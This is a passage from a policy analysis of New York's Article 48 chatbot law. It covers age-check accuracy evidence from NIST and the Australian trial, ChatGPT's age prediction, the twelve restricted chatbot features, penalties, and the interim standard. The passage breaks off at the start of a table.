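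The rules on actual knowledge raise a different problem, because people tell chatbots so much about themselves. Kelley Drye lists four sources of actual knowledge in the 2025 draft: a user's own statement that they are a minor, the result of an age check, commercial data that could reveal their age, and other reliable evidence. The platform then had ten business days to change the user's status. A social media user might state their age in a profile, but a chatbot user might mention it in one line of a long conversation, and that line might be false. Software that scans messages for ages could mistake a 40-year-old novelist for a child if the novelist tests a line of dialogue such as "I'm 15 and my parents don't understand me."

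EPIC pointed out that the draft let a platform use data it already held to classify someone as a minor without certification, but required certification before the platform could use that data to classify someone as an adult. A chatbot operator might therefore have years of conversations about a user's mortgage and grandchildren and still have to ask for a selfie or an email address. EPIC wanted James to let platforms use existing data once her office had approved the approach. This would reduce the number of new checks, but operators would have to analyse private conversations to estimate age, which some adults might find more intrusive than a selfie.

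Chatbot operators also had less time to prepare. The Age Check Certification Scheme advised new applicants to apply within 30 days of the rules' publication on 29 July for the best chance of certification before the rules took effect. That period ended two months before Hochul signed the chatbot law. Operators can buy a method that another company has had certified, but the certifier checks that a certificate matches the method's intended use. Approval for a social media platform therefore may not automatically cover a chatbot.

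The certification requirement may not apply to chatbots on the expected date. Article 48 takes effect under the interim standard, which has no numerical error limits or yearly certification, and NetChoice has asked a federal judge to block the SAFE for Kids rules before 25 January, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

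## What tests and use have shown about age checks, 2025 to 2026

New York limits how many minors may pass an age check but not how many adults may fail one, so the burden on adults depends on how well the methods work. The evidence is strongest for selfie checks, which researchers have tested on millions of photos. It is weaker for email checks, for which the main figures come from a company that sells such checks.

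### How accurate selfie checks are

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs an ongoing public test of software that estimates age from a face. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on about eleven million government photos with recorded ages: visa pictures, mugshots, webcam images from border crossings and portraits taken in immigration offices. Companies can enter new software at any time, and the August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

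The most accurate algorithm was off by 2.2 years on average on immigration office portraits of people aged 18 to 24, and the least accurate was off by 5.9. Most algorithms did worse on the border webcam images, which are probably closer to what a chatbot user would supply. The test did not include attempts to cheat or live sessions, in which people can adjust the camera and try again.

An error of two or three years matters much more near the age limit than it does for a 40-year-old. Rescorla and Cooper explain that the software works out a probability for each possible age and usually reports the most likely one. If the estimates form a bell curve around a person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years, then with a cut-off of 18, about 43% of people aged seventeen and a half would pass, compared with 2% of 12-year-olds. About 43% of people aged eighteen and a half would fail,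 compared with 2% of 24-year-olds.

Age-estimation software has become more accurate. On one set of visa photos, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later. But estimates for the same face can still vary considerably. Hanaoka and colleagues tested the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. From one day's photo to the next, the estimate changed by an average of about one year for the steadiest algorithm and about three years for the least steady. Lighting, hair and clothing probably account for much of this variation. A young adult could therefore fail a check one day and pass it the next.

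### How a safety margin moves errors to young adults

Services add a buffer because of this uncertainty. When the legal age is 18, a common pass mark is an estimated age of 25, and anyone estimated to be younger needs a further check.

The table gives the share of people at each age who would pass under the newest Yoti algorithm in the August 2025 update. The figures are based on immigration office portraits and averaged across both sexes and six regions of birth.

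| True age | Pass mark of 25 | Pass mark of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 17 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 24.2% | 7.3% |

A pass mark of 25 stops 93% of 17-year-olds, but it also stops 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds. With a pass mark of 28, almost no 18-year-olds pass on a selfie alone.

Older adults are much less affected. Hanaoka and colleagues also estimated the share of all adults aged 18 to 71 who would need a further check, counting each year of age equally. Raising the same Yoti algorithm's pass mark from 22 to 31 increased that share from 5.3% to 21.6%. It also reduced the share of minors who passed from 4.8% to 0.1%, in an average that gives less weight to younger children. Chatbot users are probably younger than this population, so operators might have to send a larger share of them to a second check.

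Most of this burden comes from setting the pass mark above 18. At a pass mark of 25, the Yoti algorithm sent 9.2% of adults to a further check. Perfectly accurate software would send 13%, because it would stop everyone aged 18 to 24. Greater accuracy therefore helps young adults only if operators use it to lower the pass mark.

How far operators can lower the pass mark depends on the software and the legal limits. At a pass mark of 25, 26 of the 33 algorithms would meet New York's 15% ceiling for 17-year-olds. Only 14 algorithms would also meet its 2% ceiling for both 14- and 15-year-olds. An operator using a weaker algorithm would need a pass mark above 25.

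The software has continued to improve. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers results from May 2026, in which the German company Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate (1.7%, give or take one percentage point) at a pass mark of 25. The article doesn't specify which ages or photos the rate covers, so the rate can't be compared directly with the Yoti figures.

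### Australia's trial with live users

The Australian government funded a trial that tested people in person. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) reports on 13 age-estimation vendors and gives two totals for the number of facial tests, 27,457 and 28,514. Most participants were school students, and the rest were "mystery shoppers" who tried the systems as ordinary customers would. The best systems misjudged age by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, and a check typically took about 40 seconds.

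In the trial, with an age limit of 16 and no safety margin, systems from six vendors let through 73% of 15-year-olds. They wrongly stopped about 14% of 16-year-olds according to the results table, or 8.5% according to the text beside it. The organisers had already excluded two other vendors for consistently poor results. Since a much larger share of 15-year-olds passed than 16-year-olds failed, the software seems to have overestimated teenagers' ages more often than it underestimated them.

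The Age Check Certification Scheme concluded that services often need a margin of two or three years above the age limit. For a limit of 18, it found that false acceptances became rare with a pass mark of 21 or 22. A pass mark of 21 would wrongly reject far fewer young adults than one of 25. Rescorla and Cooper cite the trial's separate test of Yoti, which wrongly rejected 53% of 18-year-olds, 50% of 19-year-olds, 32% of 20-year-olds, 11% of 21-year-olds and nobody aged 22 or over. They don't give the pass mark behind those rates, but the pattern fits a fairly small margin.

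Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial assessed more than 60 technologies of all kinds, and people have drawn different conclusions from it. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* calls age assurance practical and achievable. John Pane, chair of a digital-rights group, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about the preliminary report. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* argues that the evidence contradicted some of the preliminary report's claims in favour of the technology.

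Both readings have some support, because the systems worked on ordinary phones and for most people but could not reliably separate users a year or two apart in age. The organiser's business is certifying age checks, which is a reason to rely more on its error tables than on its praise for the industry.

### Differences by sex and skin tone

Age-estimation software mistakes girls for adults more often than it does boys. In NIST's August 2025 results, 30 of the 33 algorithms did this with minors aged 14 to 17 when the pass mark was an estimated age of 25. The newest Yoti algorithm passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys.

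For adults, the same tendency can work against men. In the May 2026 results, software submitted by Entrust wrongly stopped 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women, according to Biometric Update. Both patterns would follow if the software tends to estimate higher ages for women and girls than for men and boys of the same age. This is only one vendor's result for adults, and other algorithms may produce different results.

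Hanaoka and colleagues argue that face software responds to many features besides skin, such as cheekbones and eyebrows, so NIST groups people by region of birth, as a rough proxy for ethnicity, instead of measuring skin tone. When the pass mark was an estimated age of 25, one algorithm from the Czech Technical University passed 27% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 3% of those born in Eastern Europe. For the newest Yoti algorithm, the figures were 4% and 0.6%, with wide margins of error. Software that overestimates the ages of West African boys protects them less, but it may also make it easier for West African men to pass, so the bias does not necessarily burden adults in the same group.

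The Australian trial sorted people by skin tone and found an average error of 2.55 years for the lightest group and 3.01 years, or 18% more, for the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme considered this acceptable under the four-fifths rule, a test US regulators developed to detect employment discrimination. Under the trial's version of the rule, each group's error had to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the average.

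Average error is weak evidence of fairness because it combines guesses that are too high with guesses that are too low. It cannot show whether darker-skinned adults fail more often or darker-skinned minors pass more often. The trial's report recommends looking at those rates. It also says the trial tested too few First Nations Australians to draw conclusions about them.

### Email checks and identity documents

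Email checks rely on the records linked to an address, so they fail for different reasons. Andy Lulham of Verifymy told Vielkind that it was still relatively easy to determine whether an internet user is over 18.

Verifymy's own figures, from a 2024 paper cited by Rescorla and Cooper, show that email checks failed to confirm 11% of men and 18% of women aged 18 to 24. Among people aged 25 to 29, the checks failed to confirm 25% of men and 23% of women. So, unlike selfie checks, email checks were not more reliable for people further past 18. A 28-year-old who pays for everything through a partner's account, for example, might easily pass a selfie check but fail an email check.

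Rescorla and Cooper count all of these as false rejections, but in many of them the method probably found too few records to give an answer. That difference matters under New York's social media rules, where only an inconclusive result can lead a platform to presume that someone is an adult.

Vendors can also make their results look better by defining success loosely. If a company counts every selfie that produces an age estimate, it can report a high success rate even when many of those estimates wrongly put adults under 18. Rescorla and Cooper argue that only correct answers should count.

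The main problem with identity documents is that some adults don't have one. In a 2020 US election survey that Rescorla and Cooper cite, 15% of people aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID, compared with 4% of those aged 20 to 24 and 5% of those aged 25 to 29.

Offering several methods should leave fewer adults unable to prove their age. A rough calculation can use failure rates of 53% for selfies at age 18, about 15% for email and 15% for lack of ID. If these failures were independent, about 8% of 18-year-olds would fail both the selfie and email checks, and about 1% would also have no ID. Such failures tend to overlap, so the true shares could be several times higher.

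### Leaks and retained data

Users who show an ID face a different risk, which is that the photo of it may leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that ID photos of 70,000 users may have been leaked. Rescorla and Cooper cite a BBC report on the case to show that companies do not always protect data as they should. An ID photo normally shows a person's name, face and date of birth, so someone could use a leaked one to impersonate that person long after the age check.

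Companies can reduce this risk by keeping less data. Most of the estimation vendors in Australia said they deleted facial images immediately or processed them on the user's own device. Seven of 11 vendors were certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard.

However, Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible* quotes a warning from the trial's preliminary findings that some age-check providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age. Hackers could steal the records a company keeps in case officials ask for them, even if no law requires the company to keep them.

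A selfie or email check reveals less than a passport, but it may still identify the user. NIST distinguishes age estimation, which analyses a single face, from face recognition, which compares two photos to see whether they show the same person. An honest company can estimate an age and delete the photo without learning who the user is. But Rescorla and Cooper point out that both age estimation and age inference can give a company enough information to identify someone. An email address often contains the person's name, and a company that keeps a selfie could later run face recognition on it.

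### Proving age without revealing identity

One way to avoid trusting the company is to keep the data on the user's phone. The vendor Privately, which took part in the Australian trial, runs its estimation software entirely on the device and sends no image to a server. Its checks usually took less than five seconds, even on basic Android phones. Another vendor, Needemand, asks users to make hand movements in front of the camera and uses those movements, not the face, to classify each user as an adult or a child. The Age Check Certification Scheme described this method as promising but less mature than facial estimation.

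On-device checks still estimate age, so they have the same difficulty with people near 18. Users can also alter a device to defeat the check. Rescorla and Cooper warn that preventing this may mean limiting a service to approved devices, which would exclude some adults.

A zero-knowledge proof can give a more certain answer. In a typical design, a trusted body such as a state licensing agency puts a digitally signed record of the user's birth date on their phone. When a website asks whether the user is over 18, the phone produces a mathematical proof that the agency's signature is genuine and that the birth date is early enough. The website can check the proof using the agency's public key, but it receives no information from the record except that the user is over 18.

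Rescorla and Cooper proposed a requirement for New York that would have applied only once at least one of the two leading makers of phone operating systems supported a publicly documented version of this technology. That condition suggests that most users could not yet rely on having it in December 2025.

Adults without official documents would need another way to get the signed record, and a selfie is a poor substitute. The Australian trial found facial age estimates unsuitable for creating reusable digital credentials because they give only a probable age.

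### How ChatGPT checks ages

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the software uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, how their use changes over time and their stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics users discuss. Users don't have to do anything for this check, but it requires OpenAI to analyse their behaviour.

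If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. The user can still ask questions and create things, but the chatbot limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and some other content. OpenAI also applies these protections when it doesn't have enough information to be confident of a user's age. Much like a high pass mark for selfies, this protects more minors but also treats more adults as teenagers.

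OpenAI does not rely only on the date of birth a user gives at sign-up, and its prediction of the user's age can change later. An adult who has used the full version for months could therefore be moved to teen mode. OpenAI notifies them by email and in ChatGPT. To get the full version back, they can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

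According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. OpenAI then stops predicting the user's age. New York's social media law requires immediate deletion, so Persona might need a different arrangement for checks under that law.

In January OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access with a selfie. According to its help page, adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the full version. For others, however, the option depends on the account. Because of a temporary fault, the mobile app also shows the option to some users who cannot use it.

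A selfie may not be enough for the youngest adults. In the Australian trial, Persona's average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across groups. A 19-year-old whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor, perhaps because they ask about coursework late at night, may also look too young to pass a selfie check and would then probably need an ID.

The only public error rate is for minors. In March 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. The rate combines minors of all ages, so it doesn't show whether the system would meet New York's error limits, which are much stricter for younger teenagers.

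There is no comparable figure for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who objected more to giving additional personal details to correct the chatbot's mistake than to the extra step. Their complaints show that such errors happen, but not how often. OpenAI could show how often by publishing how many accounts it moves to teen mode and how many of those users later prove that they are adults, though this would miss some adults who will accept the restrictions rather than send Persona a selfie or an ID.

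## October 2026: what the signed law requires of chatbot operators

Article 48 requires an operator to check a New York user's age only if the operator wants to give that user a restricted feature. An adult's chance of facing a check therefore depends on which chatbots the law covers, how easily an operator can do without those features, and how it treats users it has not checked.

### Which chatbots and operators the law covers

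The definition of a covered chatbot includes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and probably also tutoring apps, talking toys and video game characters that improvise their dialogue. A tool that only summarises one document fits less easily, because its responses are not ongoing. Two days after the signing, Bot Mutiny cautioned that it had found no ruling or regulation applying the definition to a specific product. Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes an exclusion for research tools in the 2025 companion safeguards law, but the maker of a research assistant can't rely on it here, because Article 48 isn't limited to the companions that the earlier law covers.

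The operator is whoever provides the chatbot to the user, so the duty often falls on a company that did not build the underlying model. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that a clothing brand that puts a licensed model behind its own chat window shouldn't assume the law applies only to its vendor. The definition also covers the operator's affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own laptop probably has no operator except themselves, so nobody would have to check their age.

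The law exempts chatbots that an operator makes available solely for one of three purposes:

- customer service or information about a business's products, if the chatbot is unable to respond on other topics
- efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, again only if the chatbot is unable to respond on other topics
- a business's internal purposes or employee productivity, with no limit on topics

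Under these conditions, an airline's booking assistant loses its exemption if it will also help with a history essay. "Unable" is a demanding standard, since users can often get a customer service bot to discuss other subjects. A court might exempt a bot that normally refuses such requests, but the law's text doesn't mention reasonable efforts.

The exemption for internal tools covers systems used by "a business entity". The New York State Senate's original print also listed state and local government agencies, but the signed version omits them. A city department that gives its staff a general assistant therefore can't clearly rely on the exemption, even though the staff are adults. A chatbot that qualifies is exempt from the whole prohibition, including the parts on self-harm and sexual content, although other laws still apply to it.

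Article 48 covers users who are physically in New York, wherever they live, so it applies to a Texan visiting Manhattan but not to a Brooklyn resident on holiday in Florida. The text has no express exception for an operator that gets a user's location wrong. An operator that locates users by IP address will miss a user in New York whose VPN makes them appear to be in Ohio, so a cautious operator might apply the restrictions more widely than the law requires.

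### The twelve restricted features

The table puts the New York State Senate's list into plain words. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the statute.

| What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggests that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was sad while you were away" |
| States or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | Calls itself the user's friend or therapist |
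| Presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal | "I think your second draft is better" |
| Flatters the user | Tells a beginner that their first poem deserves a prize |
| Raises the user's emotions without being asked | "You seem lonely tonight" |
| Uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | Brings up last week's panic attack |
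| Misleads minors about being a machine without feelings | Claims to have a hidden consciousness |
| Simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general's rules identify | None until she writes such rules |
| Endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol | Encourages a user to skip meals |
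| Encourages secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals or appropriate adults | "Don't tell your parents about our talks" |
| Puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails | Prolongs a chat with a distressed user when it should refer them to a hotline |
| Produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Explicit role-play |

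Some of these harms are part of how chatbots ordinarily talk, and a user's request for them doesn't generally make them lawful. Only the clause on the user's emotions makes an exception for direct responses to a prompt. The clause on opinions covers "prompted or unprompted" outputs, so an adult whose age hasn't been checked is requesting a restricted feature when they ask an assistant which of two drafts it prefers. The assistant could still reply that the second draft has a clearer argument, as long as it doesn't present this as a personal view. Asking a chatbot to play Sherlock Holmes would also be a request for a restricted feature for this adult, because the first clause covers fictional human characters.

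The limits of the law's prohibitions are unclear in places. Brinsa relays an example from FPF, the privacy think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be harmless encouragement or prohibited flattery, and it implies that the chatbot has feelings. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Justine Gluck, an analyst at FPF, said several categories are broadly worded or undefined.

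It is also unclear whether a single slip breaks the law. The law defines the features as "design features" that do one of the listed things "at any point" during an interaction. The attorney general could argue that one flattering reply is a violation. An operator that had trained its model not to flatter could answer that a stray sentence isn't a design feature. The operator's argument has support in the text, but "at any point" makes it risky to rely on. Under a recent California law, SB 1119, operators mostly have to make a reasonable effort to prevent such behaviour, according to Brinsa. New York's law has no comparable defence.

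### When a restricted feature is lawful

Under Section 1801, an operator may provide a restricted feature to a user in New York only if it does not actually know that the user is a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not one.

Because the law requires both, an operator can break it even when no child is involved. Suppose an operator gives a 45-year-old woman a chatbot that remembers personal details without ever checking her age. It doesn't know her to be a minor, since she isn't one, but it has still broken the law because it didn't use a permitted method to check. Hochul's press release, quoted by Bot Mutiny, described the effect the same way, saying that a company must have "first confirmed the user is not a minor" before it offers anyone the features.

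Under the same wording, an operator that withholds all twelve features from everyone in New York need not check anyone's age, because it provides nothing that section 1801 restricts. An operator that offers even one of the features must check everyone who can use it. For example, an operator that switches off memory still needs age checks if its chatbot gives opinions.

Section 1804 requires an operator to "make available more than one age assurance method to covered users". The better reading is that this describes how to carry out a check that section 1801 calls for, although read alone it would require every operator to offer age checks, even one that provides no restricted features. Section 1801 is the only part that makes an operator's conduct "unlawful", and the attorney general can sue over acts that the article makes unlawful.

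### Why "actual knowledge" and the age check fit together

The signed law keeps both the age check and the "actual knowledge" standard, although The Business Council objected that they contradict each other. The wording is awkward because a "covered minor" is a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. Read literally, the law requires an operator to use an age-check method to determine that it doesn't know a user is under 18.

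An operator might try to exploit this by searching its own records for proof that a user is a minor and, finding none, checking no further. That would make the reference to permitted methods almost pointless, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. Fox Rothschild likewise concluded that, despite the "actual knowledge" wording, operators may offer the features only after using a permissible method.

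The age-check condition and the actual-knowledge definition make sense together if the first covers operators that don't check users' ages and the second protects operators that check properly but get a wrong answer. If a 17-year-old passes a permitted selfie check, the operator has used a permitted method and doesn't know that he is a minor, so it may lawfully provide the features.

This protection also matters to adults. Even the better selfie checks let some 17-year-olds through, and an operator liable for each of them would have a strong reason to raise the pass mark further or demand an identity document from everyone.

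The protection lasts only while the operator doesn't know the user is a minor. If the 17-year-old later mentions his birthday, the operator may gain actual knowledge and would then have to withdraw the features. Article 48 doesn't define actual knowledge or give the operator a grace period to act on it. It borrows the SAFE for Kids Act's methods, but perhaps not the ten business days that the draft rules under that Act gave platforms.

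The definition is less helpful to an adult whom a check wrongly classes as a minor. The operator can't actually know that she is under 18, because she isn't. But no method has determined that she is an adult, so she must go without the features until she passes another check or wins an appeal, if the operator offers one.

### Four people ask about yesterday's health worry

The memory clause shows how these conditions work. Suppose four people in New York use the same general-purpose assistant. On Monday evening, each tells it about a recurring headache and a fear that it might be a brain tumour. On Tuesday evening, each starts a new session and asks the assistant what they said about the headache.

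| User | Does the operator know the user is a minor? | Has a permitted method cleared the user? | May the assistant use Monday's information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, never checked | No | No | No |
| Adult who passed a check | No | Yes | Yes |
| 16-year-old who has given their age | Yes | No | No |
| 17-year-old who passed a check | No | Yes | Yes, until the operator learns their age |

An adult whose age has not been checked and a 16-year-old get the same result for different reasons. The adult can change it by passing an age check, but the 16-year-old can't change it, even with a parent's permission.

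Both can get around the restriction by typing the worry in again, because the assistant would then be using information from the current session. This is a small nuisance for someone with a headache but a larger one for someone who has spent weeks describing a complicated illness. Staying in the same session helps for only twelve hours, since the clause also covers anything the user disclosed earlier than that. Brinsa points out that the statute doesn't define a session, so it is unclear whether closing an app for five minutes and reopening it starts a new one.

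The restriction can also make users less safe. In another FPF example that Brinsa relays, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar containing peanuts. The restriction may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. The same would apply to an adult with the allergy whose age hasn't been checked. An operator could have its chatbot ask about allergies whenever someone asks about food, since that doesn't draw on the old conversation, but the operator would have to foresee each such situation.

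The clause restricts how operators use the information but doesn't stop them from storing it. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quoted Hochul as saying that chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. But a message containing such information can stay on the operator's servers, and the user can probably still scroll back to it. The clause therefore protects privacy less than Hochul suggested, and it makes the assistant less useful to users whose age has not been checked.

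### Penalties and who can sue

Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48. She can act after a violation or when one is about to happen, and can ask a court for an injunction, damages, repayment of money obtained through the violation, and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. She must also run a website where the public can submit complaints. Users, including adults who wrongly fail an age check or whose data an operator mishandles, cannot sue under the article, but they may have claims under other laws.

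Article 48 doesn't define what counts as one violation. It could be one restricted output, one affected user or one badly designed feature. Providing one restricted feature to 1,000 users without checking their ages could cost an operator up to $25 million if each user counts separately, or up to $25,000 if the feature counts once. By comparison, the companion safeguards law sets a maximum of $15,000 a day, so a week of non-compliance could cost up to $105,000.

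A court can also order an operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, says this extends to AI models. For a large operator, losing a model could be more expensive than the fines. The power might protect adults if an operator trained face recognition software on their age-check selfies. The operator could reply that it obtained the selfies lawfully and only misused them, and the law's wording leaves some room for that defence.

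Operators can't avoid liability through their terms of service. For example, a term that made parents cover the penalty when a child lied about their age would be void. A court must hold related companies liable together if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and this would prevent the state from recovering money.

### What operators can do about unchecked users

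Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, says operators can either remove the restricted features for New York users or establish that anyone who seeks them is an adult. An operator can combine the two by giving everyone a limited version and offering an age check to those who want the restricted features. An adult could then get help with spreadsheets without a check but would need one for the assistant to remember a long illness. EPIC, the privacy group, had recommended a similar arrangement for social media feeds.

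An operator could instead check everyone at sign-up and turn away those who don't pass, or charge unchecked users more, because Article 48 forbids neither. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. The law doesn't require those restrictions, but an operator might decide that a separate version for teenagers isn't worth building.

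Operators with narrow products can also confine the chatbot to one subject and claim an exemption. Others could block users in New York altogether, but they would give up a large market.

The limited version is the best outcome for adults who dislike age checks, but it is risky for the operator because language models don't follow instructions perfectly. Suppose an operator has a million conversations a day with unchecked New Yorkers, and its chatbot flatters the user or gives a personal opinion in one out of every 10,000. Those 100 slips could bring penalties of up to $2.5 million a day if each one counted as a violation. The operator could argue that such slips aren't design features, but it wouldn't need that argument for users who have passed an age check.

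So the law gives operators a reason to check even adults who don't want the restricted features. The strength of that reason depends on how James interprets "at any point". Operators can offer the limited version fairly safely if she pursues only chatbots built to flatter or to simulate friendship, but many will probably prefer to check everyone if she pursues operators over isolated sentences.

### The interim standard from 1 January

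During the 24 days before the SAFE for Kids Act takes effect on 25 January, operators must follow the interim standard in section 1804. It requires them to use "reasonable" age assurance methods and offer users a choice of at least two, one of which must either avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A choice between an email check and a selfie check would satisfy this, as would a choice between a selfie check and a passport check.

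The anonymity option is less useful for chatbots than it sounds, because an operator usually already has a subscriber's name and payment card. At most, an outside company could confirm that the subscriber is an adult without giving the operator any other new information.

The lack of error limits and certification makes it easier for operators to comply in January, because they can use software that nobody has tested against New York's ceilings. It also lets them set lower pass marks and reject fewer young adults. But it leaves adults with less protection, since Section 1804 doesn't mention appeals or presume that people with inconclusive results are adults. If neither the email check nor the selfie check can establish a 60-year-old's age, that person might have to show a document or do without the features.

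The law does not exempt existing accounts. Someone who has used a chatbot's memory for two years loses it on 1 January unless the operator has checked their age. A check from 2026 may count, because the test in section 1801 is whether the operator "has used" a permitted method, with no date specified. It is less clear whether an adult who passes an uncertified check in early January must take another once the stricter rules apply. An operator could argue that the first check was allowed when it took place. If James disagrees, some adults will have to prove their age twice within a few weeks.

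### Which duties continue after 25 January

The duty to offer more than one method of verifying age belongs to the interim standard, but most press accounts of the signing implied that it always applies. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported that companies must offer multiple methods beginning on 1 January, which is correct for that date. Gioino and LaCasse also reported the duty without mentioning that it is interim. All three left out the anonymous alternative and reported only that at least one method must not depend on government ID, or must not depend on it alone. *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026) included the alternative but also presented the duty as general.

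Section 1804 imposes the duty only "to the extent" that certain rules are not in effect. It names two sets of rules, joined by "or": the chatbot rules that James may write under section 1803 and the age-check rules under the SAFE for Kids Act. Fox Rothschild and Bot Mutiny both treat the standard as lasting only until regulations are available. On that reading, an operator could offer a selfie check alone from 25 January, because the SAFE for Kids rules generally require a second method only when the first relies on government ID.

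The "or" could also mean that the interim standard continues for as long as either set of rules is missing. James has not written rules for chatbots, so operators would then have to keep offering at least two methods after 25 January as well as meeting the SAFE for Kids rules. They could comply with both, so this reading isn't absurd. But the temporary reading seems more likely, because section 1803 permits James to write rules without requiring her to. If she never did, a standard that looks designed to fill a gap would become permanent. Article 48 therefore may not guarantee adults a choice of methods after 25 January.

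Under a separate subdivision of section 1804, operators may use information collected for an age check only to determine whether the user is a minor, and they must delete it immediately after the attempt unless state or federal law requires them to keep it. This applies from January onward, whichever method the operator uses.

The duty covers information collected "for the purpose of" determining age, which clearly includes a selfie taken for an age check. It probably doesn't cover two years of conversations that the operator collected to run the chatbot, even if the operator later analyses them to infer that the user is an adult. An adult who avoids the selfie this way would leave no new image, but the operator could keep the conversations.

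### Changes that could come before or after the start date

Bot Mutiny cites one news report that gives the start date as 1 June 2027, a date it could not reconcile with the bill. It also notes that the Senate's page for the law lists an approval memo, which was not read for the paper. New York governors use these memos to explain why they signed a bill, and sometimes to record changes agreed with legislative leaders, which the legislature then passes in its next session.

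Hochul has made this kind of agreement on AI before. When she signed the RAISE Act, a New York law on developers of the most advanced AI models, she and the legislature had reportedly agreed to amend it the following January, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Supporters of the chatbot bill knew it might be changed too. In June, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, urged Hochul to sign the bill "as passed".

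A similar agreement on Article 48 is possible, but there is little evidence of one. ABC News, LaCasse and Yanes mention no agreed amendment in their reports of the signing, and all three give the start date as 1 January, as in the signed text. If the legislature moved the start to June, the SAFE for Kids rules would come first and the January gap would disappear, unless a court had blocked those rules. But the legislature returns in January, so it would probably pass any such change after the law already applied to operators.

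James can also change how the law works by writing rules under section 1803, and the act allowed her to begin as soon as Hochul signed it. Bot Mutiny had found no such rules by 30 October. Her office took ten months to finalize its draft rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, so complete rules for chatbots by 1 January are unlikely. Her rules could define a session, set a grace period for operators that learn a user's age, and decide whether adults with inconclusive results may use the restricted features. She could also require checks for more features, because the act lets her identify other designs that simulate companionship.

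## November 2026: the objection that adults must prove their age

Reclaim The Net published Cindy Harper's attack on the law twelve days after Hochul signed it. Harper argues that New York treats everyone as a child until they prove otherwise, and that the features it withholds from children include ordinary warmth and memory. An adult who wants a normal chatbot must therefore prove their age, and the proof will be stored alongside the record of their chats.

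The claim about the chat record means the objection is about more than inconvenience. A shop assistant who glances at a driving licence before selling a bottle of wine learns little else about the customer. But a chatbot operator may already hold months of someone's questions about debt, illness or a failing marriage, and a name and photograph would show whose questions they are.

The objection's weakest point is the word "must". Adults have to prove their age only if a chatbot without the restricted features isn't worth using, or if operators refuse to offer one.

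### The default for adults

Harper is right about the default for the restricted features. An operator must withhold them from an unchecked adult, just as it must from a known minor, and under the interim standard it can't take the adult's word for their age. It may believe a user who claims to be a minor. This difference makes sense because few adults would pretend to be children to get a more limited chatbot, while children have an obvious reason to claim to be older.

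The default does not extend to the chatbot itself. Article 48 has no rule about opening an account, sending a message or receiving an answer, so an operator can give anyone a pancake recipe without checking their age. Another New York bill, S 5668, would require a check even for that. According to FIRE, a free-speech group, it "would make every user, including adults, verify their age before chatting". Harper's first premise therefore describes S 5668 better than it describes the law Hochul signed.

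Some adults also faced a similar default before New York imposed one, because OpenAI gives ChatGPT users the teenage version when it can't tell how old they are. OpenAI can relax that policy if too many adults complain, but operators in New York must follow the statute.

### What a general assistant can do without the restricted features

How much an adult loses without an age check depends on what they use the assistant for. The table applies the list in the New York State Senate's text to six ordinary uses. Neither James nor the courts have confirmed these readings yet.

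| Use | What an unchecked adult can still get | What the operator has to leave out |
|---|---|---|
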